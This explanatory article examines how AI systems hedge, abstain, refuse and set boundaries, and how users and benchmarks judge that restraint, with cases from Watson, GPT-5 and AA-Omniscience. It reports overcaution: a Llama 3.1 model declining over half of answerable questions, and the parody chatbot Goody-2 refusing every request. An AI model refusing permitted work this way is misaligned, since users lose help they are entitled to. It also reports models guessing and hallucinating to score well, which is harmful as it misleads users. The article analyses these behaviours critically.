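# Doubt, refusal and boundaries as signs of competence in AI systems

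## What it means for a system to recognise its limits

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other strings of characters. Developers fit that distribution to a very large body of writing, and the program uses it to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out requests.

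An AI system can produce a reply to almost any question, whether or not it has good grounds for one. Developers therefore train it to express doubt, admit ignorance and refuse some requests. Many people see this restraint as a sign of intelligence, because they think a capable system recognises the limits of its knowledge and declines requests it should not fulfil. Whether users judge systems this way in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of restraint they encounter and which of their judgements researchers record.

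### One question, four replies

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Three other systems might be given the same question. One replies that the date is probably in October, but that it is not sure. Another replies "I don't know". The third replies that it will not give out a private person's date of birth.

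DeepSeek's flat answers were hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Their plausibility makes them harmful, because "15 June" looks just like a correct answer. Models are prone to this error with birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If the date wasn't in its training text, a model that guesses has 364 wrong dates to choose from and only one right one.

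The reply that offered October with a warning used a hedge, meaning words or a number attached to an answer to show how sure the system is. The user still gets an answer and can decide whether to rely on it. How useful the hedge is depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated system marks a hundred answers as "70% sure", about seventy of them are correct. If a system added "I may be wrong" to every reply, it would sound modest, but users couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

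A system abstains when it says "I don't know" because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. Abstention prevents hallucinations, but a system that never answered would never hallucinate, so developers also have to watch for over-refusal, which is declining questions or requests that the system could properly have answered. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test in which a version of the Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but declined to answer 56.77% of the questions that had an answer.

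The system that withheld the date on grounds of privacy presented its reply as a policy refusal, in which a system declines a request that it could carry out but that a rule or value forbids. The user cannot tell whether the system had the right date, a wrong one, or none.

A system that closes a conversation because the user keeps pressing and turns abusive is setting a boundary, which means stating or enforcing a lasting limit on what it will do or put up with. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a real instance. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave two of its models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users. The models are to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when a user asks them to end the chat. The user can then send nothing more in that conversation but can start a new one.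 Unlike a policy refusal, which turns down one request and leaves the conversation open, this ends the conversation. Anthropic's main reason was unusual. It was exploring whether the welfare of its models might matter, and it says it is deeply uncertain about the answer.

Researchers use "refusal" and "abstention" inconsistently, so someone reading several papers can easily mistake one behaviour for another. Nahar and colleagues call "I am unable to answer" a refusal, although the systems in their experiment had no rule against answering. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, the automatic grader's instructions count both "I am not sure" and "I don't know" as abstentions. Wen, Yao and colleagues use "abstention" most broadly in their survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), treating it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals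 over potential harm.

They also propose a formal model of the decision, and it shows why an engineer might want one word for all of this. For a query x and a draft answer y, the system designer defines three scores between 0 and 1:

- a(x), how far the query can be answered at all;
- c(x, y), how confident the model is in the draft;
- h, how well the query and the draft accord with human values.

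If any score is 0, the system should decline. If all are 1, it should answer. Otherwise, it should partially abstain, with the designer choosing the balance between answering and holding back. The engineer therefore treats ignorance and impropriety as inputs to one decision about whether to release the draft. To the user, however, a low a(x) means "nobody could tell you that", a low c(x, y) means "I don't know", and a low h means "I shouldn't tell you", and people have no reason to think equally well of all three.

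von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, kept the grounds apart. They sorted refusals into 16 categories under the two heads of their title, and complained that earlier collections had mostly covered the "should not" side. There is some evidence that the split exists inside the models too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined the internal representations of models with openly available weights, and found a commitment to declining that both kinds of refusal share, with further structure that differs by kind.

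### "I can't" and "I won't"

When people refuse a request, the reason they give implies who is responsible for the refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea from the study of human conversation to chatbots. Speakers who say they are unable to help place the fault in themselves, those who cite a rule place responsibility on an outside authority, and those who object on moral grounds blame the person who asked.

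"I can't" and "I won't" should lead listeners to different judgments. A system that says "I can't" is admitting a limit on its ability, which bears directly on its competence. Listeners may think less of it for lacking the ability, or more of it for recognising the lack. "I won't" doesn't address ability and may even imply it, since there is little point in forbidding what a system cannot do. Listeners are left to judge the rule, the company that wrote it, or the system's manners, and someone who finds a policy refusal priggish may still think the system clever.

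In practice, the wording of a refusal often hides whether the system was unable or unwilling to comply. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had another model classify the replies, after checking its labels against human ones. Among the replies that did not comply, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited a policy, 1% claimed inability and 23% gave no reason. Few claims of inability were to be expected, since every prompt was harmful. The refusals without a reason matter more here, because they leave the user to guess whether the system could have complied. Some older models usually gave no reason, including GPT-4o, which gave none in 92% of its refusals. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and the classifier found none that were softened with a hedge.

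OpenAI discourages unexplained refusals in at least some cases. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks why the assistant will not write erotica. The reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. An acceptable reply names the company policy that prevents the assistant from writing it and offers what help remains. In effect, the assistant has to say that it is not allowed to write erotica instead of falsely claiming that it is unable to.

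Li and colleagues analysed what models write but did not ask users how they interpreted it. It is reasonable to expect that people distinguish "can't" from "won't" in a machine's reply, as they do in another person's, but this needs its own evidence.

### Six judgements that are easy to confuse

"People prefer systems that admit ignorance" could mean at least six things, and studies differ in which of them they measure.

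Satisfaction with a single reply is the narrowest measure. Nahar and colleagues showed each of 599 participants 18 questions with replies and asked after each one, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", on a scale from 1 to 5. They also measured perceived accuracy, which is how likely the person thinks the reply is to be correct, but only for answers, since an abstention contains nothing that could be accurate.

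Perceived competence is how able or intelligent people judge a system as a whole to be, whatever its real ability. Stated trust is an attitude, a person's reported willingness to depend on a system, and it is also usually a judgement of the whole system. Reliance is acting on a system's answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust. They write that trust guides the intention to rely, but that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between a subjective perception and behaviour that an observer can record. Choice between systems is which of two systems a person picks when both are on offer.

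An invented case shows how far a user's satisfaction with a reply can differ from her view of the chatbot's ability, her trust in it and her choice of which chatbot to use. Ruth is filling in her tax return the evening before the deadline. She asks her usual chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of her home office. It replies that it does not know how this year's rules treat her situation and suggests that she check with the tax authority. She is annoyed and would rate the reply 1 out of 5. She would rate the chatbot's ability 4, because its past answers have held up and she can see that the rules did change, and she would say that she trusts it. Then she asks a rival chatbot, which she considers rather glib, gets a figure at once and enters it on the form. The following week she opens the rival first, out of habit.

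Ruth's usual chatbot scores high on perceived competence and stated trust but low on satisfaction and choice. She relied on the rival without trusting it. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would report that admitting ignorance benefits a chatbot, while one who watched what she typed into the form would report the opposite.

The split between trust and reliance also appears outside invented examples. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students, who also thought aloud as they compared answers from human experts with answers from AI. The students trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more. The paper suggests that they thought the experts knew more but faced social barriers to consulting them that they didn't face with a chatbot. Interviews like these are good at bringing out people's reasons but poor at showing how common a pattern is,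 so the finding establishes little more than that trust and reliance can diverge.

A recurring measurement problem in this field is that different judgements of a system can be hard to tell apart when researchers collect them together. At the end of their experiment, Nahar and colleagues had participants rate the system on 12 attributes, including "competent", "intelligent", "trustworthy", "useful" and "likable", and state whether they intended to use it in future. Statistically, all 13 items behaved as a single measure. People who found the system likable, for example, also tended to find it competent. The researchers sensibly averaged the items into one score, but this left the study without a separate measure of perceived competence. The design does separate judgements of individual replies from judgements of the system, which matters because people can dislike single refusals without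 rating the system lower.

The other problem affects records of real use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs preserve what users typed next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Ruth's log with her usual chatbot would end at the suggestion that she check with the tax authority, so it would not show whether she was impressed or switched to a competitor.

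### The claim as an argument

The belief that restraint makes a system look intelligent can be laid out in four premises:

1. Knowing one's limits is part of competence.
2. Systems that decline or hedge do know their limits.
3. People notice this.
4. People therefore rate such systems more highly and choose them more often.

"Know" in premise 2 need not imply inner awareness. It is enough that a system hedges or abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and gives policy refusals to the requests it should turn down. Even this cannot be assumed, since in the tests that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Each premise needs its own test, and the results for premises 3 and 4 may differ between hedges, abstentions, policy refusals and boundaries.

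## Where the public expectation came from and what surveys show

The idea that a competent person knows where their knowledge ends is much older than computers. Its best-known source is Plato's *Apology*, a version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial in Athens in 399 BC. Socrates tells the jury that a friend once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess replied that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, who didn't consider himself wise, so he went looking for someone wiser. After questioning a politician with a reputation for wisdom, he concluded that he was slightly wiser than the politician, because neither of them knew anything worthwhile but only the politician thought he did.

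Socrates later questioned the craftsmen, who he admits knew things that he didn't. But they wrongly thought that skill in a trade qualified them to speak on far larger questions. In the *Apology*, then, having knowledge and knowing its limits are separate accomplishments, and the craftsmen had only the first. Socrates also says that whenever he showed that someone else was ignorant, the bystanders assumed he must know the answer himself. They took him for an expert even though he professed ignorance, perhaps only because he was so good at exposing other people's errors.

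### Expert systems at the edge of their knowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s engineers built expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists in a narrow field. Researchers later criticised them much as Socrates had criticised the craftsmen. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) named brittleness as one of the two major limitations in building large software, and gave expert systems as an example. A brittle program works well on the problems its builders foresaw but fails on others.

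MYCIN was a program for diagnosing bacterial infections and recommending drugs. When a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN gave no warning that the case lay beyond its competence, so the advice looked the same as its good advice.

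When a user entered that the patient was dead, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", which indicated a limit, but very poorly. The program could reject input it couldn't process, but it couldn't detect when one of its rules was inadequate for the case.

One defence of MYCIN was that any physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, and could read about the program's limitations in its documentation. This is reasonable for a specialist tool, but it relies on users to know the program's limits. It is a much weaker defence when the users are members of the public who turn to a system because they don't know the subject.

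### Watson and the five question marks

The complaint about expert systems circulated mainly among researchers, but millions of people watched IBM's Watson play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against the show's two greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

Watson was a question-answering computer that measured its confidence in its answers. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, it ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue to find and score possible answers. The more algorithms independently arrived at the same answer, the higher Watson's confidence, and it pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough. Television viewers could see a panel showing Watson's leading answers, with a bar for its confidence in each.

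The rules of the game made this restraint worthwhile. On an ordinary clue worth v dollars, a right answer earns v, a wrong one loses v, and silence leaves the score unchanged. A player whose answer has a probability p of being right can therefore expect to gain pv − (1 − p)v, or (2p − 1)v, by answering. Ignoring what the other players might do, this is positive only if p is above one half. David Ferrucci, who led Watson's development, explained in Markoff (2011), *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, that Watson "doesn't want to look stupid" when it lacks confidence.

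Watson did look stupid once, in Final Jeopardy, where contestants place a bet and then have to respond, so it could not stay silent. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another named after a battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" Both human players correctly answered Chicago.

IBM's researchers explained that the question marks signalled very low confidence. Silicon UK's *Lessons Learnt As IBM’s Watson Wins At Jeopardy* puts it at about 30%, while Mind Matters (2019) quotes Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about Watson, as giving 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. On either figure, Watson would probably not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue. It had also bet only $947 of its more than $36,000.

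"That's smart," Ferrucci said of the small bet. But Markoff reported that many viewers guffawed, and Silicon UK reported that people on Twitter soundly mocked the machine. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* called the answer shockingly far off the mark and printed it with a single question mark, so readers couldn't tell from the article that Watson had signalled any doubt.

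Watson had behaved well by an engineer's standards, since it had a low estimate of its chances, displayed it and bet accordingly. But viewers were judging the answer, and they could see without knowing anything about airports that Toronto was a poor guess in a category called U.S. Cities. The five question marks didn't explain how a machine could miss that. Ferrucci explained only afterwards that Watson gave category names little weight because they are an unreliable guide to the answer.

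On another clue, about items stolen from a museum, Watson had only 32% confidence in its first choice. It said it was going to guess, and guessed correctly. Silicon UK reports that episode without ridicule. Watson hedged in much the same way in both cases, and the obvious difference is that only this answer was right.

Baker adds that the team had considered programming Watson to say it didn't know when it had low confidence in its answers, but decided to let it guess. This made sense for the score, because in Final Jeopardy a player loses the bet by giving no answer as well as by giving a wrong one, so even a 14% chance was worth taking. The embarrassment did little lasting harm, as Watson went on to win with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600, and Markoff described the contest as a vindication for the whole field of artificial intelligence.

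### Apologies, disclaimers and a chatbot that refused everything

Over the following decade, many people got used to hearing voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa say "Sorry, I don't know that" or something similar. The evidence of how they took this is mostly anecdotal, but they might plausibly have taken it as a sign of stupidity. An assistant could give the same apology whether it had misheard the question, lacked the feature or lacked the information, and the user could often find the answer in seconds with a search engine.

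ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had the opposite problem of giving a fluent answer to almost anything. Early versions often reminded users that they were talking to an AI language model, and the interface carried a general notice that the answers could be wrong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don’t know'* observes that people have regularly ignored such warnings and got into trouble.

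An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar suggests that a standing warning does little by itself to lower trust in a chatbot (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A small icon warning that the information might be incorrect did not lower trust among the participants who saw it. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to check the claim, and some of them may have been warier to begin with. Participants also found a false claim more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

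ChatGPT also declined some requests outright, and by early 2024 this was familiar enough to parody. Goody-2, a chatbot its makers advertised as the world's most responsible AI model, refused everything. Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* quotes examples from a February 2024 *Wired* article. Goody-2 declined to write an essay on the American Revolution because it might glorify conflict or sideline marginalised voices, and it would not explain why the sky is blue in case the explanation led someone to stare at the sun. In *GOODY-2*, Lacher, one of its creators, claims a score of 0% on accuracy tests and reports that it responded to over half a million messages in its first two weeks.

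People took the chatbot Goody-2 as a joke about AI companies. Nerlich (2024), in *Responsible AI to the max*, discussed it alongside ChatGPT's own refusals, which she could assume her readers had encountered, and quoted the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell praising whoever had made it. Brian Moore, one of its two creators, continued the joke in Slashdot's *Pranksters Mock AI-Safety Guardrails with New Chatbot 'Goody-2'* (2024), where he described plans for an extremely safe image generator that would produce either full darkness or no image at all.

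The joke works because Goody-2 gives careful ethical reasons for refusing every request, even one to add two and two. A policy refusal can suggest good judgement if the system turns down a dangerous request and answers a harmless one that resembles it, but Goody-2's refusals show no sign that it can tell the two apart.

Connecticut Public's *Introducing the new chatbot called Goody-2* (2024) opened with HAL 9000's refusal in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An astronaut orders HAL, the ship's computer, to open the pod bay doors, and it replies, "I'm afraid I can't do that." The presenter found the line "still terrifying". HAL phrases the refusal as inability, but the audience understands that it could open the doors and won't, so they don't take the refusal as a sign of stupidity.

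### The "I don't know" that people applauded

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, X user Kol Tregaskes asked it whether the virtual machine it was running on was in Europe or the United States. After 34 seconds it replied, "I don't know – and I can't reliably find out." Tregaskes posted the reply with thanks, and the post spread widely. Woznicki reports in *ChatGPT 5 answered "I don't know"* that Elon Musk called the reply impressive and that some users saw it as an early sign of progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

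TechRadar was also enthusiastic, reasoning that people may trust a chatbot's answers more if it admits when it can't answer. But it acknowledged that "I don't know" could look like a malfunction to anyone who doesn't realise that the alternative is an invented answer.

Some Reddit users were more sceptical. One asked ChatGPT how reliable its admissions of ignorance were, and it replied that it was generally good at recognising what it didn't know but sometimes held back a reasonable answer. That is weak evidence, because a model can be as wrong about its own reliability as about anything else. Another user reworded Tregaskes's question and got the answer that part of the infrastructure was in the United States and part in Europe. Woznicki concludes that the original question was badly put. But that answer doesn't identify which computers are handling a particular conversation, so the original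 "I don't know" may well have been right.

People praised GPT-5 for saying nearly the same words that drew complaints when voice assistants said them. Part of the reason is probably what people thought each system would otherwise have said. Someone who asks a voice assistant for a simple fact expects to hear it, so an apology is disappointing. By 2025, chatbot users had years of experience with invented sources, statistics and quotations, so they could imagine the system confidently answering "Europe" and be glad that it hadn't.

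The question mattered too. Few readers of Tregaskes's post could have said where the machine was, and a program plausibly had no way to find out. Watson's viewers, by contrast, knew the clue had an answer because two people beside the machine had just given it. GPT-5 also explained in the same sentence why it didn't know, whereas *Jeopardy!* viewers had to work out what Watson's question marks meant. GPT-5's users had also seen it answer many other questions, whereas nobody had seen Goody-2 do so.

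These explanations fit the cases, but they come after the fact, and the cases differ in many ways at once. Watson gave a wrong answer with a warning attached, while GPT-5 gave no answer. The audiences also differed. The people who praised GPT-5 were mostly AI enthusiasts reacting to a screenshot. Only Tregaskes had wanted to know where the machine was, so the others could admire the "I don't know" without missing an answer they needed. Separating these influences requires controlled experiments in which the same people judge both answers and abstentions to the same questions.

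### What people tell survey researchers

No representative survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a direct question about whether an AI system should admit that it doesn't know something. The closest questions are about accuracy, trust and the conduct of AI companies.

In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It has held back some of the questions, and none of those it has released mentions doubt, ignorance or refusal. The closest went to the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots. Pew asked them how much each of five things was a reason for this, one of which was "I don't trust them to give accurate information". Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, give these results:

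| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

About 23% of all American adults avoid chatbots and give distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. This doesn't show whether they want chatbots to say "I don't know" more often. Some who gave this reason might start using a chatbot that abstained when it was unsure, while others who gave it may want one that gets the answer right and would count an abstention as another failure.

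People who use chatbots seem fairly content with what they learn from them. Among the 2,605 users in Pew's sample, 86% use them to search for information and 42% to get medical advice. 58% said chatbots help how informed they are, while 10% said chatbots hurt it. Those figures measure how useful people feel chatbots are, so a false answer that a user never discovers would count in the chatbot's favour.

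The public is much less happy with the industry. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and that about six in ten have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. A person can want companies to slow down and still want a straight answer from a chatbot, so these findings don't necessarily show a demand for more restrained systems. Distrust of the companies might make policy refusals less welcome, since the companies write the policies.

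*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with fieldwork that began in November 2024. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, only 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI.

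This is the same gap between stated trust and reliance that appeared in the student interviews, but on a far larger scale. It is also a reason to be cautious about any survey that asked whether AI should admit ignorance. People would very likely agree that it should, much as they would agree that people should check an AI's answers, even though two thirds of them don't.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closest to a direct test. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts, with four possible replies per prompt. Participants ranked the replies and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the company's Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

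On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, random ranking would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on prompts closely related to two of the Spec's principles of honesty and humility, that the assistant should express uncertainty and that it should not go beyond what the user has asked for. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People therefore agreed with OpenAI's rules more on admitting doubt than on some of the subjects where a model may refuse on principle.

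This method helped because participants reacted to actual replies, so they couldn't just endorse humility in the abstract. Still, the result falls short of showing that people want systems to admit ignorance. OpenAI chose prompts on which the ideal reply was a matter of opinion, and expressing uncertainty about a contested moral question differs from failing to supply a date or a tax rule. The participants had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they represent the public. The model that stood in for the Spec had been trained on human preference data, which could have raised the agreement.

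OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A study participant can rank an uncertain reply first without giving anything up, but someone who gets that reply when they need an answer that evening has to do without it or look elsewhere.

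## Why knowing one's limits counts as competence, and whether systems have it

Most tests of AI systems ignore the argument's first premise, that knowing one's limits is part of competence. They count only right answers, so a system that leaves a question blank scores no better than one that gets it wrong. Engineers who want to measure this skill let the system choose which questions to answer, a method called selective answering. They report its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can usually lower its error rate by skipping the questions it is least sure about, but this also lowers its coverage.

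### What a wrong answer costs

Two hypothetical systems with the same knowledge face the same 100 questions. They would give the same answers, but System A answers every question, while System B declines the 25 on which its confidence is lowest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 66 |
| Wrong | 30 | 9 |
| Declined | 0 | 25 |
| Coverage | 100% | 75% |
| Error among answers given | 30% | 12% |
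| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 70 | 66 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 40 | 57 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −20 | 39 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −200 | −15 |

A beats B 70 to 66 on accuracy alone. B wins comfortably if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and at 3 points per wrong answer A scores lower than it would have by answering nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that ties the penalty to a level of confidence. The test tells the system to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the system can expect to score

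p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by giving it. The bottom of the last fraction is always positive, so the expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays when the system's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, and "I don't know" is better when it doesn't.

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, the rule that governed Watson's buzzer on an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 0.9 gives 9. A threshold of 0 gives no penalty, as on most tests, so even a wild guess is worthwhile.

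The table also shows how small the penalty for a wrong answer must be for A's approach to be better. On the 25 questions that B declined, A got 4 right and 21 wrong. Those guesses improved its score only if the 21 wrong answers lost fewer points than the 4 right ones earned, so B comes out ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about a fifth of the credit for a right one. In a pub quiz without penalties, A is the better teammate. Ruth would be better off using B for her tax return, since a wrong figure could lead to a fine, while a missing one would require a phone call to the tax authority.

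Which system is more competent therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, and that depends on the user's situation rather than on either system. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely harm, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They settle for stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, even an arbitrary one. A system that can judge its own answers could then decline more often at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5, which they call behavioural calibration.

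This suggests that the competence is the ability to tell one's stronger answers from one's weaker ones. How often to decline is a separate decision, and a system with excellent judgement might be right to decline rarely when the stakes are low.

### How ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models mark answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers compete on tests like these, so they have a reason to build systems that guess. Human ratings can also encourage guessing.

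In a post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two real models like A and B, both from OpenAI, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model would rank slightly higher on right answers alone, although it made almost three times as many errors.

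The newer model's restraint is less impressive when its errors are counted as a share of the questions it answered. It answered 48% of the questions and was wrong on 26% of all the questions, so more than half of its answers were false. It still did better than o4-mini, which was wrong in about three quarters of its answers, but it answered many questions that it should have declined.

### The system that always declines

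An obvious objection is that a system replying "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong. It would beat both A and B with a penalty of 9, and even with a penalty of 1 it would beat both OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which would score −4 and −51.

These results are less absurd than they look. A silent system scores zero whatever the penalty, so it beats only systems whose errors do more harm in total than their right answers do good. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, Ruth would be better off with no adviser than with B. But a version of B that took the penalty into account could decline more questions, answer only those it was nearly certain of, and score higher than a silent system.

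The objection does show that a low error rate proves little by itself. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that would never hallucinate because it would look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never answer beyond its limits, but it could answer so little that nobody would think it clever. Socrates' craftsmen had the opposite problem, since they had knowledge but no sense of its limits.

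A system with little knowledge may recognise its limits more easily. In their post, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Declining well is therefore more of an achievement in a system that could have answered many similar questions.

To detect excessive caution, researchers have to include questions that the system should answer and count how often it declines them. HalluLens, a 2025 test of hallucination, does this. Nahar and colleagues cite its finding that the Llama 3.1 model with the lowest hallucination rate declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems, but it illustrates how a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining many questions it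 should answer.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some newer tests penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models can't search the web, and they are told that declining is better than being wrong, so they should answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

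The score is 100 × (c − i)/n, where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions. This is a penalty of 1, meaning that an incorrect answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, and a model that always declines scores zero. When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. They acknowledge this as a limitation, but also report that no tested model came close to doing so. The model that answered the fewest questions attempted 42% of them, and the next attempted 65%.

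Claude 4.1 Opus led at the time, with a score of 4.8. GPT-5, in a high-effort setting, got more questions right (39% against 36%), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. It was wrong on about half the test, even though it had been told to decline when unsure. General ability was also a poor guide to the score. Some models that did well on Artificial Analysis' broader intelligence index did badly here, while Llama 3.1 405B, already an old model, did well.

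The scores have since risen a great deal. By early September 2026, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra in first place with 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, so it and Carbon make a second real counterpart to A and B. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how each reached its score:

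| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or only partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about one-ninth for Carbon. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Fable's score would drop close to zero and Carbon's would be about 45.

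Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on only about one in twenty questions, and most of the gap between its score of 54 and a perfect 100 comes from questions it declined or got partly right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score to mean that even the best models are far from reliable. Its headline also calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis ranks another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, first on that measure. Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% but didn't reach the top three on the overall score.

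The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct. A model that always declined would have a perfect rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%, but Artificial Analysis didn't list it among the top three on either accuracy or the overall score. It could be very good at recognizing its limits, or it could hardly ever answer, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

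These results are the best evidence for the argument's second premise, that systems which decline know their limits. A model that declined at random would lose the same proportion of its right answers as of its wrong ones. Carbon kept many right answers while giving very few wrong ones, so it must have been able to tell them apart to a considerable degree. But the evidence is narrower than the premise, because the models were asked short factual questions, had no search engine, and had been told to decline when unsure, an instruction few users give at the start of a conversation.

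Kalai and colleagues argued that adding a few specialist tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards went on rewarding guesses. That has changed somewhat. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, lists AA-Omniscience among the tests in the company's main index, so a developer who wants to lead that ranking now has a reason to care about wrong answers. Artificial Analysis also explains that its Decision Index, a separate ranking, uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know", and adds an option to decline.

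### Questions that nobody could answer

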